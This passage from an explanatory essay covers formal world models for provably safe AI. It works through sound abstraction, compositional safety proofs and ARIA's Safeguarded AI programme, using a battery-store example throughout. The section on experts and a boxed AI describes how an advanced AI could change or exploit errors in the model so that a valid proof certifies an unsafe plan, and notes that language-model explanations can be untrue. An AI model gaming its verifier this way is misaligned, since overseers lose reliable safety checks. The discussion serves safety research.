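where both sides run from left to right. On the left, the fine model takes a step, and the modeller then looks up the coarse description of the result. On the right, the modeller looks up the coarse description first, and the coarse model then takes a step. The symbol ⪯ means that the right-hand side must allow everything the left-hand side can produce. In other words, no step of the fine model may lead to a coarse state that the coarse model rules out.

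The condition covers a single step, but it extends to any number of steps. After each step, the coarse model still allows a correct description of the fine state, so the condition applies again to the next step. Every history of the fine model therefore has a matching history in the coarse one. If a verifier proves that no coarse history ends in overheating, no fine history does either. The coarse model may also have histories that match nothing in the fine model.

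The relation can link one fine state to two coarse ones. If a sensor can't distinguish 49.8 degrees from 50.2, for example, the modeller can let the coarse states overlap in that range. The verifier then has to start from both coarse states.

### What ten-degree bands can prove

Suppose the temperature x of the hottest cell follows the rule x′ = 0.9x + 4, where x′ is the temperature one step later. The cell settles at 40 degrees, and each step removes a tenth of any excess above 40. A cell at 58 degrees cools to 56.2 and then to about 54.6.

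Now suppose a modeller keeps only ten-degree bands, each of which includes its lower end but not its upper end. Applying the rule to both ends of a band gives the range of possible next temperatures, and the coarse model must allow every band that this range touches:

| Band now | Next temperature | Bands the coarse model allows next |
|---|---|---|
| 30 to 40 | 31 to 40 | 30 to 40 |
| 40 to 50 | 40 to 49 | 40 to 50 |
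| 50 to 60 | 49 to 58 | 40 to 50, or 50 to 60 |
| 60 to 70 | 58 to 67 | 50 to 60, or 60 to 70 |

In the 50 to 60 band, a cell at 50.5 degrees drops out of the band at the next step and a cell at 58 doesn't. The coarse model doesn't distinguish between them, so it must allow any cell in the band either to stay or to drop out. Because it allows both at every step, it also allows a cell to stay above 50 degrees forever.

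The fine model rules this out. Even a cell that starts just below 60 degrees leaves the band within seven steps, because by then its excess above 40 has shrunk from 20 degrees to about 9.6. But the coarse model is sound, because it adds a history without removing any.

How much the extra history matters depends on what the verifier has to prove. A cell in the 40 to 50 band can only stay there, so the coarse model is enough to prove that a cell starting in that band never reaches 50 degrees. But it isn't enough to prove that an overheated cell cools below 50 within ten steps, even though that claim is true.

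Deleting the option of staying in the 50 to 60 degree band would make the coarse model unsound, even though hot cells do cool down eventually. The model would imply that any cell in the band is below 50 degrees one minute later, so a gatekeeper could let charging resume with a cell at 56.2 degrees.

Narrowing the bands is a legitimate way to recover the lost precision. Two-degree bands are still too wide, because a cell in the 50 to 52 band moves to between 49 and 50.8 degrees and so may stay in the same band. With one-degree bands, the coarse model is precise enough to prove that any cell below 60 degrees falls below 50 within nine steps, which is close to the true figure of seven. But covering the range from 30 to 70 degrees then takes 40 bands instead of four. This is trivial for one cell, but for ten cells tracked together it increases the number of combinations from about a million to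 about ten quadrillion.

Using a better-chosen fact can take less work than adding detail. The excess above 40 degrees shrinks by a tenth at every step, which proves recovery within seven steps without any bands. A quantity like this, which measures the distance from a resting point and shrinks as the system runs, is called a Lyapunov function. Omohundro gives a similar example of a weight on a spring. An engineer can simulate its motion moment by moment, or prove that its total energy stays constant, which limits how far it swings at any future time.

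Merging states also affects probabilities. The earlier model merges temperatures into normal, hot and overheated states. Cells at 46 and 49 degrees might both count as hot, although the warmer one is more likely to overheat in the next minute. The modeller therefore needs a range of probabilities for overheating from the hot state, even if they know the exact probability at every temperature.

Some simplified models only approximate the fine one and don't contain all its behaviour. Dalrymple has called for a modelling language that can state and verify such approximations, with a proven limit on how far apart the two models can be. Suppose a simplified formula for the cells adds an error of at most half a degree at each step. Because the cooling rule also shrinks earlier errors by a tenth, the total error is at most about 3.3 degrees after ten steps and never more than 5. A proof that the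 simplified temperature stays below 45 therefore also proves that the fine model's temperature stays below 50.

### Joining models

The same call asks for three ways to combine models, including models of different kinds. A system can switch between regimes, several systems can coexist and share boundaries, or one system's output can be another's input. Each depends on assumptions at the point where the models meet.

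Switching between regimes is useful when a system obeys different equations at different times. The battery store needs one temperature rule while the fans run and another after a breakdown. The modeller has to specify every possible switch, either giving it a probability or leaving it as an open choice, and state what carries over when it happens. After a breakdown, for example, the cells start from whatever temperature they had reached.

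The switching rule may leave out a dependence between temperature and fan failure. If fan motors fail four times as often in hot air, the earlier bound of 0.5% on the probability of a breakdown within ten steps becomes 2%, which is over the operator's limit. The combined model would then be wrong even if the temperature equations for both regimes were perfectly accurate.

Models of adjacent systems must be consistent about whatever the systems share. If two battery rooms have a common wall, any heat that leaves one room through the wall must enter the other. If each modeller treats the wall as perfectly insulated, a fire in one room will never warm the other in the combined model. The models' timescales must also be compatible. If the cell model requires the air to stay below 40 degrees every minute, a building model that supplies only hourly averages can't show that this requirement is met,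 because the air could average 35 degrees over an hour and still spend ten minutes at 45.

When outputs feed inputs, engineers can use assume-guarantee reasoning, which Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, trace to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli. Each part comes with an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. To use this at the battery store, let the temperature rule depend on the air that the fans blow over the cells:

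x′ = 0.9x + 0.1a + 1.5,

where a is the air temperature. At 25 degrees this is the same rule as before. If the air is never above 35 degrees, a cell that starts below 50 stays below 50, because even at the upper end the next temperature is at most 45 + 3.5 + 1.5 = 50.

A second model covers the ventilation. It assumes that the intake air is never above 30 degrees, and a proof shows that the fans and ducts then warm it by at most 5 degrees. The air that reaches the cells is therefore at most 35 degrees, as the cell model assumes. Combining the two results guarantees that the cells stay below 50 degrees as long as the outside air is no warmer than 30, without a joint analysis of the cells and the ventilation.

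### A missing connection

Now suppose the exhaust vent is next to the intake, so a fifth of the air the fans draw in is exhaust at cell temperature. With outside air at 30 degrees, the temperature rule becomes x′ = 0.92x + 4.4. The cells settle at 55 degrees instead of staying below 50, and a cell that starts at 40 passes the limit after 14 steps.

The proofs about the cells and the ventilation are both still correct. Neither contains the mistake, which was to treat intake air as outside air. Once the modeller includes the path from exhaust to intake, a new proof is possible, but it guarantees safety only when the outside air is at most 25 degrees.

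Missing connections are especially dangerous when someone is looking for them. In a 2024 online debate about formal verification, Omohundro cited Rowhammer, an attack on memory chips. Programmers rely on a digital model in which a bit keeps its value until a program changes it. By accessing certain memory cells very often, an attacker can cause electrical effects that flip bits in neighbouring cells, and can use this to extract cryptographic keys. The digital model is not a sound abstraction of such a chip, so properties proved about software may not hold when it runs there. Omohundro wants a formal model of the electrical effect, which an AI could use to rewrite programs so that they provably avoid the dangerous access patterns. This would work for Rowhammer because engineers already know about it, but it would not help them discover new attacks of this kind.

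### A common language for models

Specialists write their models in languages that are hard to combine. An epidemiologist may use differential equations, while a logistics planner may use Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens representing goods or tasks move between places. Dalrymple's call lists more than twenty kinds of model that a common language should represent. It treats the division of modellers into groups that don't know each other's abstractions as part of the problem.

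Dalrymple hopes to give uncertain knowledge a mathematical foundation comparable to the one databases have. In 1970 the computer scientist Edgar Codd proposed the relational model, a general mathematical account of stored data, and the query language SQL grew out of it. The most ambitious goal is a single composite model of every process critical to protecting humanity from catastrophic risks. The call began with this mathematical work because most of the programme's thesis depends on progress in it.

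Dalrymple's programme has invested heavily in category theory, which describes things by the maps between them and how those maps combine. About nine of the 22 funded theory projects it lists have category-theoretic terms in their titles. Category theory is attractive because it is general, so a mathematician can prove a rule for connecting outputs to inputs once, then apply it to both Markov chains and differential equations.

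Libkind and Myers (2025) set out one such framework in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*. They leave the definition of a system open and ask, for each kind of model, what its systems and interfaces are, how the interfaces connect, and what counts as a map from one system to another. Such maps include coarse-grainings, which replace a detailed system with a simpler one. Earlier frameworks that treated patterns of connection as objects in their own right could relate only systems with identical interfaces. This is a serious restriction because simplifying a system often simplifies its interface too.

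The framework gives conditions under which modellers can simplify parts separately and then join them. At the battery store, one engineer might reduce the ventilation model's output to "cool air" and "warm air", and another might write a coarse cell model that takes these as inputs. The joined coarse model is a simplification of the joined detailed model if the simplified interfaces are compatible with the connection. The interfaces are incompatible if "warm" starts at 30 degrees for one engineer and at 35 for the other. Libkind and Myers add that modellers can't always characterise the behaviour of a whole system in terms of its parts, though they can often derive some of it.

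Capucci and Myers apply this approach to assume-guarantee proofs. A part has a state s, receives an input i, moves to a new state u(s, i), and shows an output v(s) to the other parts. The modeller certifies it by proving two implications:

φ(s) and α(i) imply φ(u(s, i))

φ(s) implies γ(v(s))

Here φ means the state is safe, α is the assumption about inputs, and γ is the guarantee about outputs. The first line means a safe state and an input that meets the assumption always lead to another safe state. The second means a safe state always produces an output that meets the guarantee. For the battery cells, φ is "below 50 degrees" and α is "the air is at most 35 degrees".

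To join certified parts, the modeller checks that their guarantees, together with the assumption about the outside world, imply every part's assumption. The modeller also checks that the parts' guarantees imply the guarantee for the whole system. If both checks succeed, the whole system has a certificate, and nobody has to re-examine the parts' internals.

This works even when the parts form a loop. The argument avoids circularity because each part's output depends on its present state, not its present input. If all the states are safe now, all the outputs are acceptable now, so all the states will be safe at the next step.

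Capucci and Myers also prove a rule connecting composition with abstraction. If a modeller has certified a coarse model, and that model correctly coarse-grains a finer one, the certificate also holds for the finer model. A team could therefore prove results about simple parts and apply them to the detailed system.

Capucci and Myers's most concrete result concerns Lyapunov functions for systems of differential equations. For a part with inputs, the Lyapunov function must decrease except for a limited contribution from those inputs. When parts form a loop, some of that contribution comes from their own outputs. In the step-by-step battery model, a cell loses 10% of its excess temperature at each step. If 20% of the intake air comes from the exhaust, 2% of the excess returns, so the net loss is 8%. If all the intake air came from the exhaust, the full 10% would return, and the cells would heat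 up by 2 degrees at every step. Capucci and Myers track this feedback with a quantity they call slack, and the combined system inherits the stability of its parts only if there is enough slack.

A stable system can still be unsafe. With a fifth of the air recirculating, the cells reliably settle at one temperature, but on a 30-degree day that temperature is 55 degrees. A verifier therefore needs the Lyapunov function to show both that the system settles and where.

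*Categorical Lyapunov Theory I* (Ames, Moeller and Tabuada, 2025) generalizes Lyapunov theory by identifying a small set of axioms under which an equilibrium is stable exactly when a suitable Lyapunov function exists. *Categorical Lyapunov Theory II* (2025) extends the result from flows, which describe how states move over time, to the systems that generate them. According to that paper, such minimal axioms can't express many natural notions from the classical theory.

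These results concern what would count as a valid proof. Capucci and Myers leave practical implementation to future work, and their main example connects two abstract systems in sequence. The framework would catch the mistake if an engineer passed 38-degree air to a model that assumes at most 35, but it would miss the exhaust vent next to the intake because the wiring check covers only the connections in the diagram.

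### Deriving models from physics

A sound abstraction is only as good as the more detailed model it simplifies, which may itself simplify a still more detailed one. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want to base these chains of models on physics. They argue that any physical system can be approximated as a classical or quantum computation. The main task is then to bound the error and work out how it affects the device's behaviour. They would like a theory of this kind for locks, motors and DNA synthesisers, and suggest formalising the hierarchy of approximations that physicists already use.

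Dalrymple and colleagues consider this approach very ambitious and expect computation to be one of its main difficulties. They suggest building the model in layers, as science does when it treats fluids as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms. They also add a condition to the specification that the system must never leave the range in which current theories are known to be accurate.

That range is very wide for ordinary engineering. In the 2024 debate, Omohundro relied on the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that the Standard Model and general relativity together cover everything in everyday experience. These theories apply at energies up to about 100 billion electronvolts, while chemical bonds involve less than ten electronvolts. Dark matter and the interiors of black holes remain unexplained, but they have no measurable effect on a battery.

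*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns that a safety proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physics is next revised. This is a weak objection to a proof about batteries. *Quantum General Relativity and Effective Field Theory* (2022) describes the whole core of present physics as an effective theory, valid at ordinary energies whatever happens at higher ones. A deeper theory would have to reproduce its successful predictions in that range, much as relativity left Newton's equations good enough for building bridges. Goertzel's warning has more force for an AI that could build devices that operate outside that range. The extra condition in the specification is meant to exclude such devices.

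### The freezing of water

The more serious objection in the debate was that knowing the fundamental laws doesn't provide a usable model of everyday things. One participant argued that physicists have no general method for deriving a model at one level from the laws of the level below. They make different approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors, and usually rely on measurements at the higher level to choose them. Someone who knew quantum field theory but had never seen water freeze would have no idea how it freezes under pressure, or that it forms a solid called ice VII.

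Another participant, who had worked on molecular simulations, defended the physics. Quarks form protons and neutrons, these form nuclei, and nuclei and electrons form molecules. At each stage, physicists know what they are leaving out and why it is negligible. A computer of unlimited power that started from the Standard Model should therefore calculate the correct freezing point. This participant disagreed with the sceptic about whether the laws of physics determine how water freezes, but thought the sceptic was probably right that no one could formally verify the result with a real computer.

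Calculating the melting point of ice shows how much can go wrong between the levels. *Training Dataset Matters for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) describes the method. Researchers simulate ice and liquid water with the atomic nuclei moving as classical particles, and find the temperature at which the two phases are equally stable. They then add a correction for the quantum behaviour of the nuclei, calculated from the difference in the nuclei's kinetic energy between ice and liquid.

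That correction is not negligible. Heavier nuclei behave more classically, and water made with heavier forms of hydrogen melts at a higher temperature: 3.8 degrees Celsius with deuterium and 4.5 with tritium, compared with zero for ordinary water. The paper infers from this trend that fully classical water would melt above 4.5 degrees. A model that ignored quantum effects in the nuclei would therefore get the melting point wrong by more than 4.5 degrees, even if everything else in it were exact. Nobody can measure classical water, so this error estimate depends on measurements of real substances.

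The electrons need a separate approximation because exact equations for so many of them are too hard to solve. With one widely used approximation, the paper's direct simulations give liquid water a density of 0.925 ± 0.020 grams per cubic centimetre, compared with a measured value of about 0.997 near room temperature. The paper tests machine-learned substitutes by whether they reproduce these slow simulations, so a substitute could pass and still inherit the error. Chemists are still examining the methods in papers such as *Assessment of First-Principles Methods in Modeling the Melting Properties of Water* (2025) and *How reproducible are first-principles simulations of liquid water?* (2026).

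A scientist may accept a known error of 7%, but a safety proof needs a limit on the error that holds in every situation the proof covers. Comparing a simulation with measurements can't establish that limit on its own, because it gives the error only in the situations that were measured.

Omohundro accepts that some steps in the derivation from fundamental physics lack a formal justification, including the step from quantum equations to the statistics of measurements and the step from moving particles to statistical descriptions of matter. Both have very strong empirical support, so Omohundro would add them to the formal model as axioms and watch for adversaries able to control matter finely enough to violate them. This is reasonable, but the resulting model no longer follows from fundamental law alone.

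Physics offers some support for mixing derivation with measurement. *Effective Field Theory for Spontaneously Broken Symmetry* (2024) points out that Newton could explain the planets' orbits without knowing what was inside the planets. Unknown small-scale detail affects the larger theory only through the values of its parameters. When nobody can calculate those values, researchers have to measure them. A battery engineer does the same by measuring how well a cell conducts heat, then using that number, or the range the measurements support, in the heat equation.

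Empirical rules are less reliable when a powerful optimiser applies them. Omohundro proposed having AI systems prove that their bridge designs follow the rules engineers already use. A critic replied that someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could design one that followed the rules and still collapsed. Engineers developed the rules for people trying to build good bridges, so experience with them is weak evidence about the safety of strange designs that an adversary might find and that still follow the rules. Omohundro agreed that current practice is unlikely to withstand powerful adversaries, and argued that this is a reason to model the attacks formally too.

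Even a perfect theory of physics would leave out facts that a safety proof needs. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of whether a molecule is toxic to humans, which depends on what human cells contain as well as on physical law. At the battery store, nobody can deduce from physics which battery cells left the factory with a defect, so someone has to inspect them, or the model has to allow for defects in any of them.

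## The UK Safeguarded AI programme's plan for who writes the models

Building a formal world model requires someone who knows the equipment to say how often a fan fails or how many battery cells leave the factory with a defect. It also requires someone to turn that knowledge into mathematics and someone to decide how much risk is acceptable. Dalrymple's plan for dividing up this work became the basis of ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. The programme has since changed course, and the AI it planned to use has changed even more.

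### The Open Agency Architecture

Dalrymple, writing as davidad, published an early version of the plan in December 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. That version separates three jobs that one large neural network might otherwise do together. The first is to learn a world model from scientific data and find out what people want. The second is to plan using that model, and the third is to act in real time.

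AI services called modellers would draft the formal model from human ideas, so people's work would be more like reviewing code than writing it. Some modellers would look for sequences of events that the model allows but people would find very surprising. At the battery store, for example, the model might allow the cells to cool during fast charging with the fans off, and an engineer who saw this would know that the heat equation has a mistake. A version-control system would record who had reviewed each part of the model, where reviewers deferred to one another and where they agreed to disagree.

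Other services, called elicitors, would help people express their wishes in the model's language. They would also look for outcomes that satisfy the stated wishes but that people would reject, such as keeping the batteries cool by never charging them.

A planning system would then search for good policies (rules for choosing actions), and a bargaining program would choose among them on behalf of everyone affected. The post doesn't settle on one bargaining rule. A standard one, from the mathematician John Nash, selects the policy with the largest product of the parties' gains compared with no agreement. Suppose three charging policies would give the store's owner gains of 6, 4 and 1, and the neighbours gains of 1, 3 and 4. The products are 6, 12 and 4, so the rule selects the second policy. The stakeholders would still vote on whether to deploy it.

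The plan depends on what Dalrymple calls the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis, the claim that a world model can be accurate enough for the task and still be fully understood by a group of people, the way people understand existing science. Dalrymple expected that if the hypothesis was false, people would find out before deployment, and the plan would fail without causing a catastrophe. That is plausible if nobody manages to build a model at all, but less plausible if the reviewers believe they understand a model that omits something important, such as the exhaust vent next to the air intake.

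### Experts, assistants and a boxed AI

The 2024 thesis replaced the post but kept most of its division of labour. Dalrymple wanted AI "copilots" to develop the models with human domain experts, who would supervise the copilots. The copilots would extract physical parameters from spreadsheets, engineering drawings and charts, find equations in scientific papers, and suggest models that fit measured data. They would also discuss parts of a model with people, much as programmers discuss proposed changes to code. For the battery store, a copilot might read the maintenance records and propose that a fan has a 0.02% to 0.05% chance of breaking down per step. An engineer might reply that the night staff often restart a stalled fan without recording it, so the upper figure is too low.

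The programme planned for AI systems to help experts write the models, because there is too much for people to write alone. The thesis quotes the AI researcher Richard Sutton, who argued that the complexity of the outside world is endless and that researchers should build in only general methods for capturing it. Dalrymple concluded that the programme should build a language in which experts and AI systems can keep adding models, rather than try to list the kinds of things in the world.

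The programme didn't want to fully automate the modelling, because nothing else in the system can catch an error in the model. Dalrymple's April 2025 call for proposals distinguishes two kinds of AI. Systems at or below human level help experts write the model and the specification. A much more advanced system, which would be unsafe to deploy directly, works inside a secure box and searches for policies and proof certificates. Nobody has to trust this advanced system, because a small program can check its certificates.

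No such program can check the model. At the battery store, the proof for quarter fan speed failed because the model guaranteed only 0.2 degrees of cooling per step. If the boxed AI could change that figure to 0.5, the upper bound would fall from 51 degrees to 48. The checker would accept the proof because its reasoning would be valid, but the cells could still overheat. Even an AI that can't edit the model may find and exploit mistakes in it. A commenter under the 2022 post wrote that anything able to find the required policy "is putting adversarial pressure on your theorem".

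The separation works only if people actually review the models, and the assistants could undermine that review too. davidad warned in 2022 that reading a language model's explanation of a formal model is no substitute for understanding the formal model, because such explanations are often untrue. In the same comment, he cited as grounds for hope that at least three people had reviewed every line of Google's several billion lines of code. But programmers can also run their code to see whether it works, whereas someone reviewing an assumed rate of fan failure has to know about fans or have data on them.

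### Who decides what counts as harm

A third group, the stakeholders, would set the acceptable risk. In the battery example, the operator chose the 1% limit alone, although the neighbours and the fire service would bear part of the risk. Under the 2024 thesis, groups like these would deliberate together on risk limits and whether to deploy a system.

They would have to settle more than a percentage. The thesis gives an example of a specification that limits the chance of harm to people who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. Leaving out other harm seems reasonable when a defective cell would catch fire whatever the controller did, but which fires are left out depends on what "nothing" means. If it means that the fans stay off, the cells might have burned anyway, so a fire that the AI causes by running the fans too slowly might not count as harm. The same fire would count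 if "nothing" means that the old thermostat stays in charge. Neither a battery engineer nor an AI has special authority to choose between these definitions.

### What ARIA bought

The 2024 thesis divides the programme into three technical areas (TAs): scaffolding, machine learning and applications. ARIA dropped the machine learning area in late 2025 and renumbered the rest in May 2026, so "TA2" refers to machine learning in a 2025 call for proposals but to applications in the 2026 thesis.

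Software accounted for most of the scaffolding funding that ARIA published figures for. Innovate UK Business Connect, which advertises research funding, listed £14.2 million for three to six teams. Some teams would spend 27 months building the system that stores models and checks proofs, and others would spend 30 months building the interfaces people would use to write and review them. ARIA would decide after the first year whether to continue.

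The software teams were to implement a language that the 22 theory projects would define. ARIA asked those projects to jointly produce one "dissertation-length definition" of the languages for models, specifications and certificates. By August 2026, seven had closed and 15 were still active.

ARIA planned to fund two to four teams on the social side of the work but funded six. According to ARIA's project list, Markus Brill at the University of Warwick studies how to combine different people's safety preferences, and Aviv Ovadya's AI & Democracy Foundation works on public deliberation about specifications. A team from the University of Birmingham and the CISPA research centre in Germany looks for ways to verify an AI's safety without revealing private information.

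The largest single award was to go to machine learning. In the first phase, up to five teams would share £1 million and spend three and a half months writing proposals. One non-profit organisation in the UK would then receive £18 million to build the AI assistants, the proof search and the methods for training verifiable controllers, and would have to raise at least £3.6 million more from other funders. ARIA barred companies and universities from hosting the work directly because it doubted that they could meet its standards for governance and security. Those standards were strict because a method for making AI meet any specification would also work for a harmful one.

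For work on applications, Dalrymple's August 2024 call offered £5.4 million to about ten teams. A second phase would then give two to four of them a further £8.2 million or £8.4 million (the call gives both figures) to build working products. Applicants had to choose a field in which the science was already settled and small differences in starting conditions didn't make predictions unreliable. The difficulty should come from the number of components involved. The field also needed an existing method of prediction or control to compare with, and potential benefits worth billions of pounds.

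In the first phase, the teams wrote their models by hand or found existing ones, since the AI tools didn't exist yet. They were asked for a series of increasingly difficult problems that the rest of the programme would use as benchmarks. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), there were nine teams, and Oxford researchers led two of the projects.

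### Eighty interviews about medicines

Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan, who run the start-up HASH, lead SAILS, one of the application projects, which deals with the supply of medicines. According to ARIA's programme page, the team interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains, then built a library and mathematical models of the processes they described. From these, the team identified the uses of Safeguarded AI that looked most promising, and it is now building and testing products with industrial partners.

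The number of interviews gives some idea of the labour involved. A supply chain is one of the easier cases for this approach, since people designed it and its parts have names and owners. But much of what the staff know about how it runs isn't written down, so an AI would have to ask them even if it had read every published paper on logistics.

The reported findings are about where a gatekeeper would be useful. ARIA does not report a proved limit on a risk such as a hospital running out of a drug, or a comparison between a verified controller and the planners who do the job now. The second phase was meant to produce such results.

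### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA set a deadline of 1 October 2025 for applications for the £18 million award, but never made the award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple says that each of the last four or five leading AI models had been more capable than expected. Many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to fund now seemed likely to arrive without it. Dalrymple had told colleagues that the selection would probably produce no winner. ARIA's chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed.

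The money went to the tooling, which expanded to include software and hardware verification. Dalrymple then became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had worked on the programme since before its launch, took over as director.

ARIA next dropped the second phase of applications, explaining that AI progress had falsified the hypothesis "that high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The original plan, which depended on that hypothesis, aimed to persuade the world's AI developers to use their most powerful systems only within proven safety limits. Dalrymple's simplified game-theoretic model suggested that they might agree if the research took less than 15 years and, during that time, the restricted systems delivered more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted ones. In a May 2026 thesis, Ammann judges timely international agreement to be less likely than before,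 and aims instead to make society more resilient to attacks and failures.

This also changes who writes the models. The 2025 plan confined the strongest AI and gave the modelling to weaker assistants. Under the 2026 thesis, fleets of AI agents produce programs, models and proofs, and a small human team steers and audits them. Ammann expects AI agents to be the heaviest users of the modelling language. People still help write models and specifications, and according to the thesis, these and their surrounding assumptions are what humans most need to audit once machines check the proofs. But the thesis no longer relies on the AI that helps with the model being weaker than the AI that benefits from mistakes in it. Ammann acknowledges part of this problem, listing among the programme's open questions whether leading AI models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

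### Cybersecurity first

The new applications work starts with software security. HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, set a precedent. Its verified components held up when expert attackers tried to break into real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. The proofs needed to verify software have taken so much human labour that they rarely covered large systems, but Ammann expects AI to change that.

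By November 2026, ARIA had committed £22 million to eight projects, more than two and a half times the budget of the cancelled second phase. The projects' targets include software that contains AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect says that each team will get £2.5 million to £3.5 million and that a red team will use AI tools to attack the finished products. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* explains that the teams work in eight-week sprints so that ARIA can keep adjusting its ambitions to what AI can do.

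These projects could make widely used software more secure, but they will test only a small part of the original idea. The 2024 applications call had excluded verified software because AI researchers already considered such work possible and valuable, and it described the world model in such work as "implicit in the specification logic". Proving that a program never reads outside its own memory requires an account of the programming language and the processor, which people designed and documented, but not of physical details such as dust in a filter. ARIA's cybersecurity call does require teams to state their assumptions and what an attacker can do. These statements form a small world model. Even so, eight successful projects would be much better evidence that AI can write large proofs than that experts and AI together can model a battery store.

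### Consistent instead of correct

For scientific models, such as those of epidemics, climate or the economy, Ammann suggests that formal methods might have to aim lower, shifting "from correctness to consistency", because the evidence comes from many kinds of source and scientists are often unsure what causes what.

Suppose a model of an epidemic predicts 300 hospital admissions a day, but the hospital model connected to it assumes at most 100. A program can find this contradiction without knowing the true number. This would be useful because large scientific models often combine the work of teams who have never compared their assumptions. But if the epidemic model predicted 100 admissions and the true number was 300, the program would find nothing wrong.

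A consistency check therefore can't support the guarantee a gatekeeper needs about what will happen in the world. Ammann does not propose using it for that. The goal in these fields, according to the thesis, is to give scientists and decision-makers models they can inspect and combine, not to certify autonomous systems.

### Promises and results

The April 2025 call included a timetable for the whole programme. Within eight months, the machine-learning award was cancelled, and the programme lost the organisation that several of the timetable's dates depended on.

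| Date | What the 2025 timetable promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | The machine-learning organisation signs off the requirements for the software and interfaces | ARIA had cancelled the award, so there was no such organisation |
| July 2026 | ARIA picks two to four application areas for full products | ARIA dropped this phase and moved to cybersecurity |
| September 2026 | The theory teams hand over a full specification of the language | ARIA's project page that month still called it an intended output |
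| August to September 2027 | The software and interfaces are finished, and the machine-learning organisation takes over their upkeep | The work is under way, but the upkeep needs a new home |
| End of 2027 | Application teams deliver products or real pilots | The programme is due to end then, with cybersecurity as its first focus |

The entry for September 2026 is weak evidence of a delay, because ARIA's *Funded projects* uses the same sentence about the intended output as older copies of the page, and ARIA may not have updated it. The theory teams have produced results, including the rules for joining certified parts that Capucci and Myers proved, but these are still some way from a language in which a ventilation engineer could describe a building.

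The loss of a maintainer could matter more in the long run. World models need constant upkeep as equipment ages and buildings change, and the software that stores them needs upkeep too. Ammann's thesis lists stewardship of the open-source tools after 2027 as an unsolved problem.

### Was it vaporware?

The reply to Hatfield-Dodds's charge of "vaporware" was that projects able to test the idea already had funding. This was a fair answer at the time, because nine application teams were starting work and the plan included money to turn the best of their models into products.

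The reply is weaker now, because ARIA let the first phase run to its scheduled end but cancelled the phase that would have built the demonstrations. In November 2026 its programme page described no gatekeeper controlling a physical system, and no world model of such a system that had been used in practice as the basis for a safety proof. ARIA gave the speed of AI progress as its reason for the cancellation. It didn't say that the modelling had failed, and nothing in the published record suggests that it had. But the demonstrations would have tested Hatfield-Dodds's objection that sound and useful models of such systems can't be built, and without them the programme can't refute it.

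"Vaporware" is still accurate for gatekeepers that control physical systems, but too harsh for the rest of the programme, which has produced published theorems and is paying teams to build the tools. The 2026 thesis keeps such gatekeepers as a goal for once the tools mature. In May 2026 ARIA still had applications money to allocate, and Ammann was undecided whether to open another call for applications in 2027, the programme's last year.

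## World models written or learned by AI

ARIA's cancelled £18 million award was partly meant to pay for AI that turns human knowledge into formal world models. In the call for proposals, Dalrymple asked for models that people could audit, that agreed with current science, and that could predict the effects of any relevant intervention. Engineers already write formal world models by hand for aircraft controllers, whose surroundings are well known. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that people can do the same for very complex systems such as the economy or a sensitive ecosystem, where AI would have to do much of the modelling.

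AI could produce a world model in several ways. A language model can write the world model as a program, a learning algorithm can sample many causal theories that fit the data, or a neural network can learn to imitate the system being modeled directly.

### Programs that a language model writes and repairs

WorldCoder, a system from 2024, used a language model to write a world model as a program and revise it when its predictions failed. At the battery store, such a system would take a log of each minute's cell temperature, air temperature, charging rate and fan speed. The language model writes a program that takes one minute's entries and returns the next temperature. A test script runs the program on the whole log and lists the minutes it got wrong. The language model then corrects the program, and the cycle repeats until the program fits the log well enough.

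Suppose the first draft assumes that fans at half speed always cool the cells by 0.5 degrees a step. This fits the log on mild days, when the air is 21 degrees and the cells are 41. But on a 33-degree afternoon, cells at 41 degrees cooled by only 0.2 degrees a step. The language model could make the cooling per step 0.025 times the gap between cell and air temperature, which gives 0.5 degrees on the mild days and 0.2 on the hot afternoon. It could instead add an exception that sets the cooling to 0.2 degrees whenever the air is above 30. If the log contains only these two kinds of day, both repairs fit it.

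The two repairs disagree if the intake air reaches 41 degrees. If charging adds 1.05 degrees a step, the proportional rule predicts that a cell at 41 degrees will reach 50.4 after ten steps. The exception predicts 49.5, so a verifier using it would pass a plan that breaks the limit under the proportional rule. Preferring shorter programs wouldn't help much, since the two repairs are about equally short. An engineer reading the code would see at once that the exception makes no physical sense, and a language model that has learned some physics might catch it too.

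For chance events, the program must return probabilities, and its score is the probability it gave to what actually happened. Suppose the log records two fan breakdowns in 10,000 steps. A program that assumes a breakdown rate of 0.02% per step gives two breakdowns a probability of 27%, and one that assumes 0.05% gives them 8%. The evidence favours the lower rate by only about three to one, but a system that keeps just the best-scoring program will drop the higher rate. The bound on the probability of a breakdown within ten steps then falls from 0.5% to 0.2%, although the data barely support the change.

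Dalrymple and colleagues like this method because AI does most of the modelling and the result may be readable by default, since language models learned to program from code that people wrote. They think it could produce a model at level 2, 3 or possibly 4 of their scale, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. They expect accuracy to be one of the main challenges. Readable code can also mislead people, because a language model may write a formal statement that doesn't mean what was intended.

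Success in computer games is weak evidence that the method will work on physical systems. A game's rules are already a program, so some program matches them exactly, and a player can restart the game as often as necessary to test a guess. The battery store has no such written rules, and its sensors are noisy, so even a good program will disagree with the log. The language model then has to distinguish noise from mistakes in the program. The operator also can't repeatedly let the cells reach 50 degrees to collect data about fires.

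### Sampling theories in proportion to their probability

A system that kept both breakdown rates, with suitable weights, would have preserved the uncertainty about which was right. Bayesian induction does this for whole theories. Bayes' rule gives each theory a weight, and dividing that weight by the total for all theories gives its posterior probability. The total is hard to compute because there can be so many theories. With ten variables, there are already about four quintillion possible causal diagrams without loops.

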